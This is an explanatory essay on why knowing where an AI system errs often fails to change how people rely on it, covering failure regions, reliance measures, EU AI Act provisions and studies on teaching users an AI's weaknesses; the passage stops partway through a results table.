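# Why knowing where an AI errs often does not change how people rely on it

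## What it means to know where an AI errs, and why that should matter

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems give advice, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a program predicts from a patient's record whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month, or a chatbot answers a question about tax. Researchers have studied such decisions for decades, at first with autopilots and factory controllers and now mostly with machine-learning classifiers and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Much of the practical advice in the field rests on the inference that people who know where an AI errs will rely on it less there and keep using it where it does well. This inference depends on several assumptions that usually go unstated, though it is plausible and attractive, partly because telling people things is easy. Any of these assumptions can be false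 of a person who really does know where the AI errs.

### The terms

A *failure region* is a describable kind of case on which an AI errs much more often than it does overall. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier that predicts hospital readmission and is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure but always right about everyone else. A doctor uses its predictions to decide who gets a place in a costly outpatient programme.

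The *error boundary* separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. For this classifier, it separates young patients with low blood pressure from the rest. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the AI's answer *h(x)* and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it is not. A *mental model* is the user's picture of how an AI behaves and when it fails. This picture may be poor; the doctor might believe that the classifier is bad with all young patients. In its simplest form, the mental model is also a function, but its input is *x′*, the features the human can see, which may differ from those the AI sees. For example, the doctor may know that a patient skips her pills, which no health record shows.

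In practice, a description of an AI's error boundary rarely separates errors from successes completely. Bansal and colleagues call such a boundary stochastic. For example, the classifier might be right about one in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure. Knowing where an AI errs therefore usually means knowing where it errs *often*, and a user who overrides it there will sometimes reject a correct answer.

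AI failures are not easy to guess from what people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", on which AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. Its examples from earlier literature include systems that miscount the letters in common words yet speak dozens of languages, though particular examples date quickly as models improve. The paper distinguishes how well the frontier matches a user's expectations from how clearly the user sees it. Nobody misjudges a calculator, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation.

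In one experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five planted errors, and then bid for the chance to use it. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. Whether the errors were in the simplest or the most complex diagrams made no significant difference. People clearly noticed how much the tool failed. Knowing a failure region should also lead them to bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had failed at, but an average bid can't show whether they did.

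*Reliance* is behaviour, as when the doctor accepts the prediction and enrols the patient. *Trust* is an attitude, here the doctor's expectation that the classifier will help her patients, whatever she then does with its output. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that the field still builds on, that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Recent work keeps the distinction. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice, and cites evidence that people may take advice despite reservations about the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). One experiment in the review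 *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) found that assertive wording raised reliance without raising trust, though another found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. A warning may therefore lower the trust people report on a questionnaire without changing any of their decisions.

*Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's answer when the user had a better option, as when the doctor follows the classifier on a young patient with low blood pressure whose chart she could have judged more accurately herself. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the AI's answer when it was the best option, as when she discards its prediction about an elderly patient and guesses. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is the best option and overriding it otherwise, as when she judges the young patients with low blood pressure herself and follows the classifier on the rest. Older work on automation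 calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are both common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common, while participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode only about 40% of the wrong advice they received. Many experiments score reliance by outcome, so accepting any wrong answer counts as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes this practice and the alternatives. For failure regions, it is fairer to judge people by whether they chose the option more likely to be right. A doctor who overrides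 a classifier that is usually wrong about similar patients has decided well, even if the classifier turns out to be right in that case.

### What the knowledge is worth

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 80% of cases and 30% accurate on the remaining 20%, its failure region. The person it advises is 75% accurate on every kind of case. Out of 100 cases:

| | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
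| Outside the failure region | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Inside the failure region | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| All cases | 100 | 82 | 75 |

A person who knows only the overall figures should accept every answer, since 82% beats 75%. A person who knows the region can do better by accepting the AI outside it and overriding inside it:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.91

Errors fall from 18 in 100 to 9, even though neither the AI nor the person has improved. The gain is the region's share of cases multiplied by how much more accurate the person is than the AI there: 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

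Knowing the region where an AI tends to err is still only a rough guide to which of its answers are wrong. Of the nine remaining errors, four are AI mistakes outside the region and five are the person's own mistakes inside it. Someone who could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones case by case would reach 95.5% accuracy, provided they stayed 75% accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong. A description of the region can raise accuracy only to 91%, but that is a large benefit from one sentence of information.

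### Four things that pass for knowing

Saying that a doctor knows a classifier fails on young patients with low blood pressure can mean four different things. She may have been told, by reading it in the manual. She may be able to state it correctly when a colleague asks a month later. She may be able to spot a patient it applies to, which is harder, because the patient is 41, one of his three blood-pressure readings is low, and no label on the screen marks him as an instance of the rule. Or she may act on it by setting the prediction aside and judging the case herself.

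Each state can occur without the next. The order isn't strict either, since an experienced user may override the AI in the right places on a hunch she can't put into words. A comprehension quiz after a training session shows that people can say where the AI errs, but not whether they would recognize such a case when busy.

Definitions differ in whether they require people to act on their knowledge of where an AI errs. Bansal and colleagues say, correctly, that awareness of the error boundary "lets" the human decide when to accept or override the AI. Such awareness makes the decision possible but does not ensure that people act on it. Schemmer and colleagues, in a definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, require people to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and also "to act upon that discrimination". The second requirement would be redundant if people who could discriminate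 always acted accordingly.

### The argument, written out

To get from "they know where it errs" to "they will rely on it less there, and decide better", one needs five premises:

1. The user holds the information firmly, believing it and still having it in mind when the decision comes.
2. The user recognizes that the present case falls in the failure region.
3. The user has something better to do than accept the AI's answer.
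4. The user finds that alternative worth the effort.
5. The user confines the change to the region.

If any one of these fails, so does the conclusion.

Bansal and colleagues ran a game in which paid online workers inspected objects with the help of a simulated AI called Marvin. In one version, Marvin erred on small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one before learning the full rule. The worker's early mental model was over-fitted, meaning that it missed some of the cases where Marvin erred. It could as easily have been over-generalized to all small shapes. A user with either model knows loosely where the AI errs but will still make some wrong decisions about when to override it.

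Even a firm and accurate rule has no effect until the user recognizes a case it covers. If the doctor never notices that a patient is in the region, she accepts the classifier's answers there as an uninformed doctor would, and the team in the numerical example stays at 82%.

The same game shows how easily researchers can assume that people have a better option than the AI's answer. Workers who distrusted Marvin could press a button marked "Compute", which supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. With practice the workers came closer to the best possible policy, so knowing where an AI errs can change how people rely on it when a perfect alternative is one click away. (The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as spam, which makes the averages look better.)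 Outside the game, people who reject an AI's answer have to produce their own. If the person in the numerical example were only 30% accurate inside the region, overriding the AI there would gain nothing, however well they knew the region. They might override it anyway, which would reduce reliance without improving decisions.

People who want to override an AI may not do so, because overriding takes effort. Lee and See, drawing on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, describe how beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. In their example, an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to engage it. With today's AI advisers, overriding often takes more effort than accepting, because the answer is already on the screen.

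*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts LLM-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. It also draws on models in which people's reliance depends on how likely they think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. A warning about where the AI errs directly informs only the first of these judgments, and leaves users' view of their own ability and the effort of checking unchanged.

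Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose the person in the numerical example has the warning in mind on 80% of the cases in the region, recognizes 80% of those, and makes the effort to override the AI on 80% of the cases they recognize. They then override it on about 51% of the region. If those cases are typical of the region, accuracy rises to 86.6% rather than 91%, so nearly half of the benefit is lost even though no single step fails badly.

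Lastly, the change in reliance has to be limited to the cases where the AI errs. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust tracks what each part of a system can do; when it is low, trust reflects the capabilities of the system as a whole. There is reason to expect low specificity, because *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after observing otherwise. A user who thinks this way will hear "it is bad at these cases" as "it is bad". If that user stops consulting the AI altogether, accuracy drops to 75%, seven points below what they would have achieved by accepting every answer without knowing where it errs.

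### Where the law counts on it

Disclaimers and instructions depend on this argument. The warning under a chatbot's text box that it can make mistakes doesn't satisfy even the first premise, that users know where the AI errs, because it doesn't say where mistakes are likely.

The European Union's AI Act requires much more of "high-risk" systems, a legal class including remote biometric identification and AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 13*, in the text as consolidated in July 2026, requires such a system to come with instructions that state its accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The provider, the company that supplies the system, therefore has a duty to tell users about failure regions. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider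 to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and disregard or override its output "in any particular situation".

Neither article applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The regulation also softened the duty on AI literacy, so organisations that had to ensure their staff's literacy must now take measures to support its development.

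Of the five premises, Article 14 covers understanding and the authority to override fairly well, but it offers much less on whether overseers have a better answer of their own or the time to find one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In one case, remote biometric identification, Article 14 goes beyond informing the overseer by requiring at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

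## How to measure the gap between understanding and reliance

Suppose a researcher teaches the doctor where the readmission classifier errs and wants to know whether the lesson worked. To measure understanding, she can give the doctor an error-prediction test, which asks whether the classifier will be right about each of several new patients. To measure reliance, she can record which predictions the doctor accepts. To measure the benefit, she can use team accuracy, which is how many patients the doctor and the classifier get right together. The doctor might do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, the doctor might predict every error and accept it anyway, or override the classifier in all the right places but make different mistakes there.

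Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured team accuracy, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither rate shows whether agreeing or switching was a good idea. Trust ratings don't show this either, because they can differ from how people behave. None of these measures tests whether people could have predicted where the AI would fail.

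### Discrimination

The simplest way to get from a record of acceptance to something informative is to split it by whether the AI was right:

discrimination = P(accept | AI right) − P(accept | AI wrong)

Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 50 percentage points. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything, or flips a coin has a discrimination of zero.

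For a known failure region there is a matching quantity, the regional difference:

regional difference = P(accept | outside the region) − P(accept | inside the region)

The two measures can differ substantially. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the AI is right on 76 of the 80 cases outside its failure region and on 6 of the 20 inside it. A person who accepts the AI's answer on every case outside the region and on none inside it has a regional difference of 100 points, the maximum. But she has rejected 6 right answers and accepted 4 wrong ones, so her discrimination is 76/82 − 4/18, or about 70 points. She followed the rule perfectly, so the 30-point shortfall comes from the rule itself. The regional difference is therefore the better test of whether people use what they know about a region, while discrimination measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones by any means.

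Comparing how often people accept predictions inside and outside a region also requires a comparison group that isn't told about the region, because people may already be wary of cases there that look odd or hard. Suppose uninformed doctors accept 90% of predictions outside the region and 70% inside it, while informed doctors accept 90% and 50%. The information then accounts for only 20 points of the informed doctors' 40-point drop, since acceptance also falls by 20 points among the uninformed doctors.

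### When accuracy rises and discrimination doesn't

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a 2026 experiment that shows how misleading team accuracy can be by itself. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on 75% of trials.

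Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. Because the advice was right on 75% of trials and wrong on only 25%, they overrode 28% of the right advice (20.8/75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7/25). Their discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was about 11 percentage points.

The researchers varied what people saw. Everyone got the AI's overall advice. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, some got a written explanation, and some got both. Splitting the published results by condition gives:

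| Shown with the overall advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Accuracy was highest with the richest display, 5.1 points above the plainest, but most of that gain would have come from accepting more advice of any kind. When an AI is right three times in four, each percentage-point rise in acceptance of all advice adds 0.75 points of accuracy where the AI is right and subtracts 0.25 where it is wrong. Acceptance of wrong advice rose by 8.4 points between the plainest display and the richest. If acceptance of right advice had risen by the same amount, accuracy would have gone up by 4.2 points with no change in discrimination,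 the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The other 0.9 points come from a 1.2-point difference in discrimination, which is far too small for an experiment of this size to tell from chance.

Accuracy and discrimination even moved in opposite directions on listings where the photograph and specification assessments agreed. The researchers had balanced the listings so that the advice was no more accurate when the two assessments agreed than when they conflicted, but people still took agreement as confirmation. Showing the assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Accuracy therefore rose by 3.8 points, while discrimination fell from 8.3 to 5.0. On listings where the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

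The researchers think the displays didn't help because they described how the AI had reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. That seems right, though the study's design also made it hard for the displays to help. In a deployed system, conflict between two assessments might well predict errors, and people who saw the outcomes might learn to use it, but the participants in this study got no feedback. The estimates of how well participants told right advice from wrong also rest on few cases, since only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool came with wrong advice.

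The experiment shows that 11 points of discrimination is very little. Only about a third of the overrides corrected an error, and every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which yields 75% accuracy. Participants would have needed about 41 points of discrimination to match that figure while still overriding 30.5% of the advice.

An exploratory analysis of the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when explanations came with them, and that much of the increase was on wrong predictions. Accuracy barely changed, so a researcher who had looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the explanations did nothing.

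### What people would have answered alone

Discrimination is also a flawed measure, because a person can score well on it without knowing anything about the AI. Someone who ignores the AI on yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, will match 60% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If matching counts as accepting, that person's discrimination is 20 points, well above the 11 in the used-car study. Participants in that study saw the advice together with the listing and gave only one answer, so nobody can tell how much of their acceptance was coincidence.

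The usual remedy is to ask people for their own answers first, then show them the advice and let them revise. By Raees and Papangelis's count, 20 of their 22 studies use a sequence like this. The sequence allows two more precise measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, which older scoring counts as over-reliance even though the advice didn't change the person's answer.

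In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos. Most of the data come from studies published between 2019 and 2024, so the AI systems are older. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Discrimination among disagreements was therefore 14 percentage points.

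People in these datasets also sided with the AI too rarely. When they disagreed with it, the AI was right about 62% of the time, but they adopted its answer only about 29% of the time. To separate the two problems, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to accept answers. The simple difference between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers depends partly on that readiness. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a careful user overrides only 2% of its answers, all of them wrong. She accepts every right answer and 92% of the wrong ones, so the difference is only 8 points.

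A comparison in the same work shows how much the general readiness to side with the AI matters. The researchers simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. That difference of 18 points isn't much better than the 14 points for people who got advice. But the tiebreakers sided with the AI far more often than those people did, and because the AI was usually right, the procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people advice. It also takes more work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

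### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

If people lose accuracy both by following an AI at the wrong rate and by following it on the wrong cases, it would help to know how much each mistake costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, worked out a way to calculate this. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

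- *R₀*, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better bet every time.
- *Rₘ* is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
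- *B* is the score the real people got.

The distance from *R₀* to *R* is the most that a person and an AI can gain by working together. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the ideal into two parts and express each as a fraction of that distance:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

If the 100 cases in the running example are yes-or-no questions, and the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's within each region, the person and the AI will disagree on 34 cases, 22 outside the failure region and 12 inside it. An ideal decision-maker who knows only which region each case is in follows the AI on the 22 and the person on the 12, and scores 91% overall. The baseline, always following the AI, scores 82%.

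Another person might also follow the AI on 22 of the 34 disagreements but pick them at random. Her reliance level is exactly right, so her reliance loss is zero. But her accuracy is about 79.5%, lower than if she had accepted everything. Her discrimination loss is about 1.3, meaning she has lost more than the whole potential gain. Telling her to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem, which is how she chooses when to follow it.

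A low discrimination loss is a good sign only for people who override the AI often enough to show which cases they can tell apart. A person who accepts every answer scores 82%, and so does the ideal decision-maker when forced to accept every answer. Her discrimination loss is therefore zero and her reliance loss is 1. The formulas attribute her whole shortfall to accepting too much, even though she has not distinguished between cases at all.

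Guo and colleagues reanalysed three older experiments, including *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 study led by Bansal in which people answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's advice had not improved the results, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but following it less often would have gained them very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is typical, information about where an AI errs is aimed at a larger problem than general advice to be more sceptical of it.

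In the first of the other two experiments, a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from using people's answers as well as the AI's. An experiment like that can't show a benefit from knowing where the AI errs, however well people learn it. In the second, a 2021 study of predictions about rearrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have changed how much people followed the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

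The discrimination losses may be overestimated. When every case is a different piece of text, the data contain only one outcome for each, so an "ideal" decision-maker fitted to those data in effect has the answers. This makes the ideal too good and real people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues used this ideal for their main results, then repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Their method also cannot show whether people chose badly because they misjudged the AI or because they misjudged themselves.

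### Testing knowledge of errors directly

None of the measures so far involves asking people what they know. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) did ask, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, because they doubted the conclusion of an earlier study in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people where an LLM fails and found no gain in team accuracy. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may correctly judge that the LLM will get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it, in which case team accuracy would stay flat even if the teaching had worked perfectly.

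They first checked whether there was anything to teach. A failure region is worth describing to users if it contains a large share of the AI's errors and if the AI errs often within it. Let *W* be the set of cases the AI gets wrong, *C* the set it gets right, and *G* a group of cases that fit some description. Then:

coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group for each right one. The failure region in the running example contains 14 of the AI's 18 errors and 6 right answers, so its coverage is 0.78 and its error ratio is 2.3. There is a trade-off between the two measures. A broad description such as "complex problems" may cover most errors but also include many cases the AI handles well, while a very narrow one may almost always identify errors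 correctly but rarely apply. Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, and note that a hospital might want a lower one.

By that standard, the regions existed, but their number depended on the model. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require, five skills met the standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill met it, accounting for 11.2% of errors. A GPT-4o user had fewer skills to remember, but remembering that one would have prevented a much smaller share of the errors.

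Finding the regions automatically was harder. The researchers rated how well descriptions written by several automatic methods matched the known regions, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Simply showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often produced scores close to 4. The method from the earlier study scored 3.25 at best. One of its descriptions included the phrase "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would not help anyone decide whether to rely on the AI for a particular question. Vague lessons, as well as the choice of measure, may partly explain the earlier null result.

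To test people's knowledge, Stringham and colleagues reused the earlier study's questions, its AI (GPT-3.5-turbo) and its automatically written descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Twenty participants said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. They did not have to answer the questions themselves.

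Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88) and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, compared with 11 for those with it. Some participants still scored as low as 25% after the lesson.

The average hides big losses in some subjects:

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
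|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

After the lesson, participants predicted the AI's errors more accurately in ten subjects, nine of which the lesson had named, and less accurately in four that it had not named. Stringham and colleagues think people matched questions in those four subjects to the wrong description. For example, the lesson had correctly said that the AI does well on questions related to sociology, and a question about the morality of someone's behaviour can look like one. Participants predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only 3 times afterwards.

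The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the overall improvement may come from having a second look. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' own network. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task. Ordinary users may get less from such a lesson than people who can ask the experimenter to explain it.

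The researchers also added five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, where the right response was to recognize that no description applied. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 0.63. Nobody could have given that response for the right reason before hearing the descriptions, so the rise partly reflects learning the rules of the test. If these questions count towards the overall score, they could account for much of the average gain.

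Still, the large changes on particular subjects, in both directions, are hard to explain by practice alone. The lesson clearly changed what people expected of the AI. We don't know whether it would have changed their reliance, because they never saw an answer from the AI that they could accept or override, and saying "I would not use AI for this" had no consequences for them. Stringham and colleagues propose to replace team accuracy with error prediction as the measure of teaching. This makes sense for judging what a lesson teaches, but it leaves out whether people act on what they learned. A study of that problem needs to measure error prediction, team accuracy and whether people accept the AI's answers, using the same people and the same kinds of case.

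### Misjudging who is better, and knowing but choosing otherwise

In *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce named two errors people make when deciding whether to rely on a machine. An *appraisal error* is misjudging whether the person or the machine would do better. An *intent error* is choosing the worse option while knowing that it is worse. In their experiment, people searched images for a target, an automated detector did the same task, and each person then chose whether to rely on their own performance or the detector's. The researchers used feedback about performance to reduce appraisal errors and training with scenarios to reduce intent errors. Feedback also helps distinguish the two, because a person who has seen both scores and still picks the lower one is making an intent error.

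Pride is one possible cause. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) studied what they call John Henry effects, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Operators with a greater personal investment in their unaided performance were more likely to make the intent error of rejecting a better machine, and less likely to make the opposite error of relying on a worse one. The programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to do otherwise may be making the second error for convenience, or may not have noticed the security flaw.

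Acceptance records alone don't show whether someone misjudged the classifier or doubted it and followed it anyway. Two doctors who follow the classifier on a young patient with low blood pressure look identical in the data, even if one believes the prediction and the other doubts it but has no time to read the chart. A researcher can distinguish them by asking, before each decision, who is more likely to be right about this patient. Accepting the classifier after answering "I am" suggests an intent error, and accepting it after wrongly answering "the classifier" is an appraisal error. However, the question itself may make people think harder than they otherwise would. These labels are also based only on accuracy, so a doctor who knowingly accepts a doubtful prediction because checking it would take an hour from sicker patients is counted as making an intent error, even though that may be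 the right choice.

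## Being taught a lesson, learning it and following it

The first premise of the argument is that users believe what they know about where an AI errs and have it in mind when they decide. Onboarding is the obvious way to achieve this. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) reports an experiment that recorded both what people had learned about an AI and which questions they then gave it to answer.

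### A model of the learner

The researchers began with a mathematical model of how people learn when to rely on an AI. In the model, a person starts with a habit, called a prior, which might be to use the AI whenever their own chance of being wrong is above some level. Each teaching example then replaces the habit only for cases that resemble the example. A doctor who has watched the readmission classifier fail on a young patient with low blood pressure will ignore it for patients who seem similar enough and keep following the habit for everyone else.

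To write this down, let *K(z, zᵢ)* be how similar a new case *z* seems to a remembered example *zᵢ*, and let *γᵢ* be the least similarity at which the person still applies that example's lesson. The examples that bear on the new case are:

B(z) = { i : K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ }

If *B(z)* contains any examples, the person decides whether to use the AI by a vote among them, weighted by similarity. If it is empty, the person relies on the prior. The threshold *γᵢ* sets what the researchers call the radius of the lesson. The doctor distrusts the classifier on all young patients if the radius is too wide, and only on near-copies of the patient she saw if it is too narrow.

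Given this model, a program can choose what to teach by repeatedly adding the example and radius that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together. This procedure provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible with a set of the same size. However, the proof assumes the first premise, because it applies only to a learner who takes up every lesson with exactly the right radius.

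When simulated learners behaved as the model assumed, four examples raised their accuracy in an image-classification task from 91.0% to 96.3%, close to the 97.9% that the best possible choices would have given. In a separate simulation of people who relied on the AI too much, 30 examples reduced the gap between their accuracy and the ideal from 16.7 points to 6.4. When the researchers added random error to the radius, the gap after teaching was 9.7 points, so about a third of the benefit was lost.

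### Nine lessons about a very regular AI

The researchers then taught real people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 in each of three groups. Participants read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question about it, either by highlighting the answer themselves or by pressing a button to let the AI answer. To give them a reason to use the AI, the researchers had cut a sentence from each passage. The cut sentence never contained the answer, but without it people could not always tell which answer was right.

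The simulated AI answered questions on 11 topics, such as plants, films and soccer, and was always right on some and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first examined a real, high-scoring model and found only a few small regions where it failed, which would have made it hard to define a correct lesson. The simulated AI's errors were much easier to separate from its correct answers than users of a real system can expect, so the conditions for teaching were unusually favorable.

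Each of the nine lessons had four steps:

1. The participant answered a question or gave it to the AI.
2. The participant saw the right answer and the AI's answer.
3. The participant saw two more questions, chosen to show how far the lesson reached and where it stopped, and a list of words typical of the topic. For plants, the list included "species", "shrubs" and "flower".
4. The participant wrote a sentence saying what kind of question this was and whether the AI was good at it.

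Participants then took a test of 15 questions, without feedback but with a bonus for each right answer. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. Participants could not see its answer before pressing the button, so they had to decide from what they knew about the AI. The lessons they had written stayed on the screen beside the passage.

The second group had simpler teaching based on LIME, a method that highlights the words behind an AI's prediction. They solved nine questions with feedback, wrote lessons and looked through nine more examples, but didn't get the contrasting questions or the word lists. The third group had no teaching but, unlike the others, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

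### Half of them learned it

The researchers read the lessons without knowing how each writer had done on the test. Of the 50 people who went through the four steps, 25 had written correct lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One person blamed "multi-faceted questions about continental species". The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, only 14 of 50 wrote correct lessons.

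Half of the people could not say where the AI erred, even though its errors were perfectly regular and they had just finished nine lessons about it, with feedback.

The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | All questions | Questions given to the AI | Questions answered alone | Share given to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
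| Taught in four steps (50 people) | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 55.2% |
| – wrote correct lessons (25) | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 53.3% |
| – wrote other lessons (25) | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 58.9% |
| Taught with LIME (50) | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 45.4% |
| Untaught, saw the AI's answers (50) | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 48.9% |

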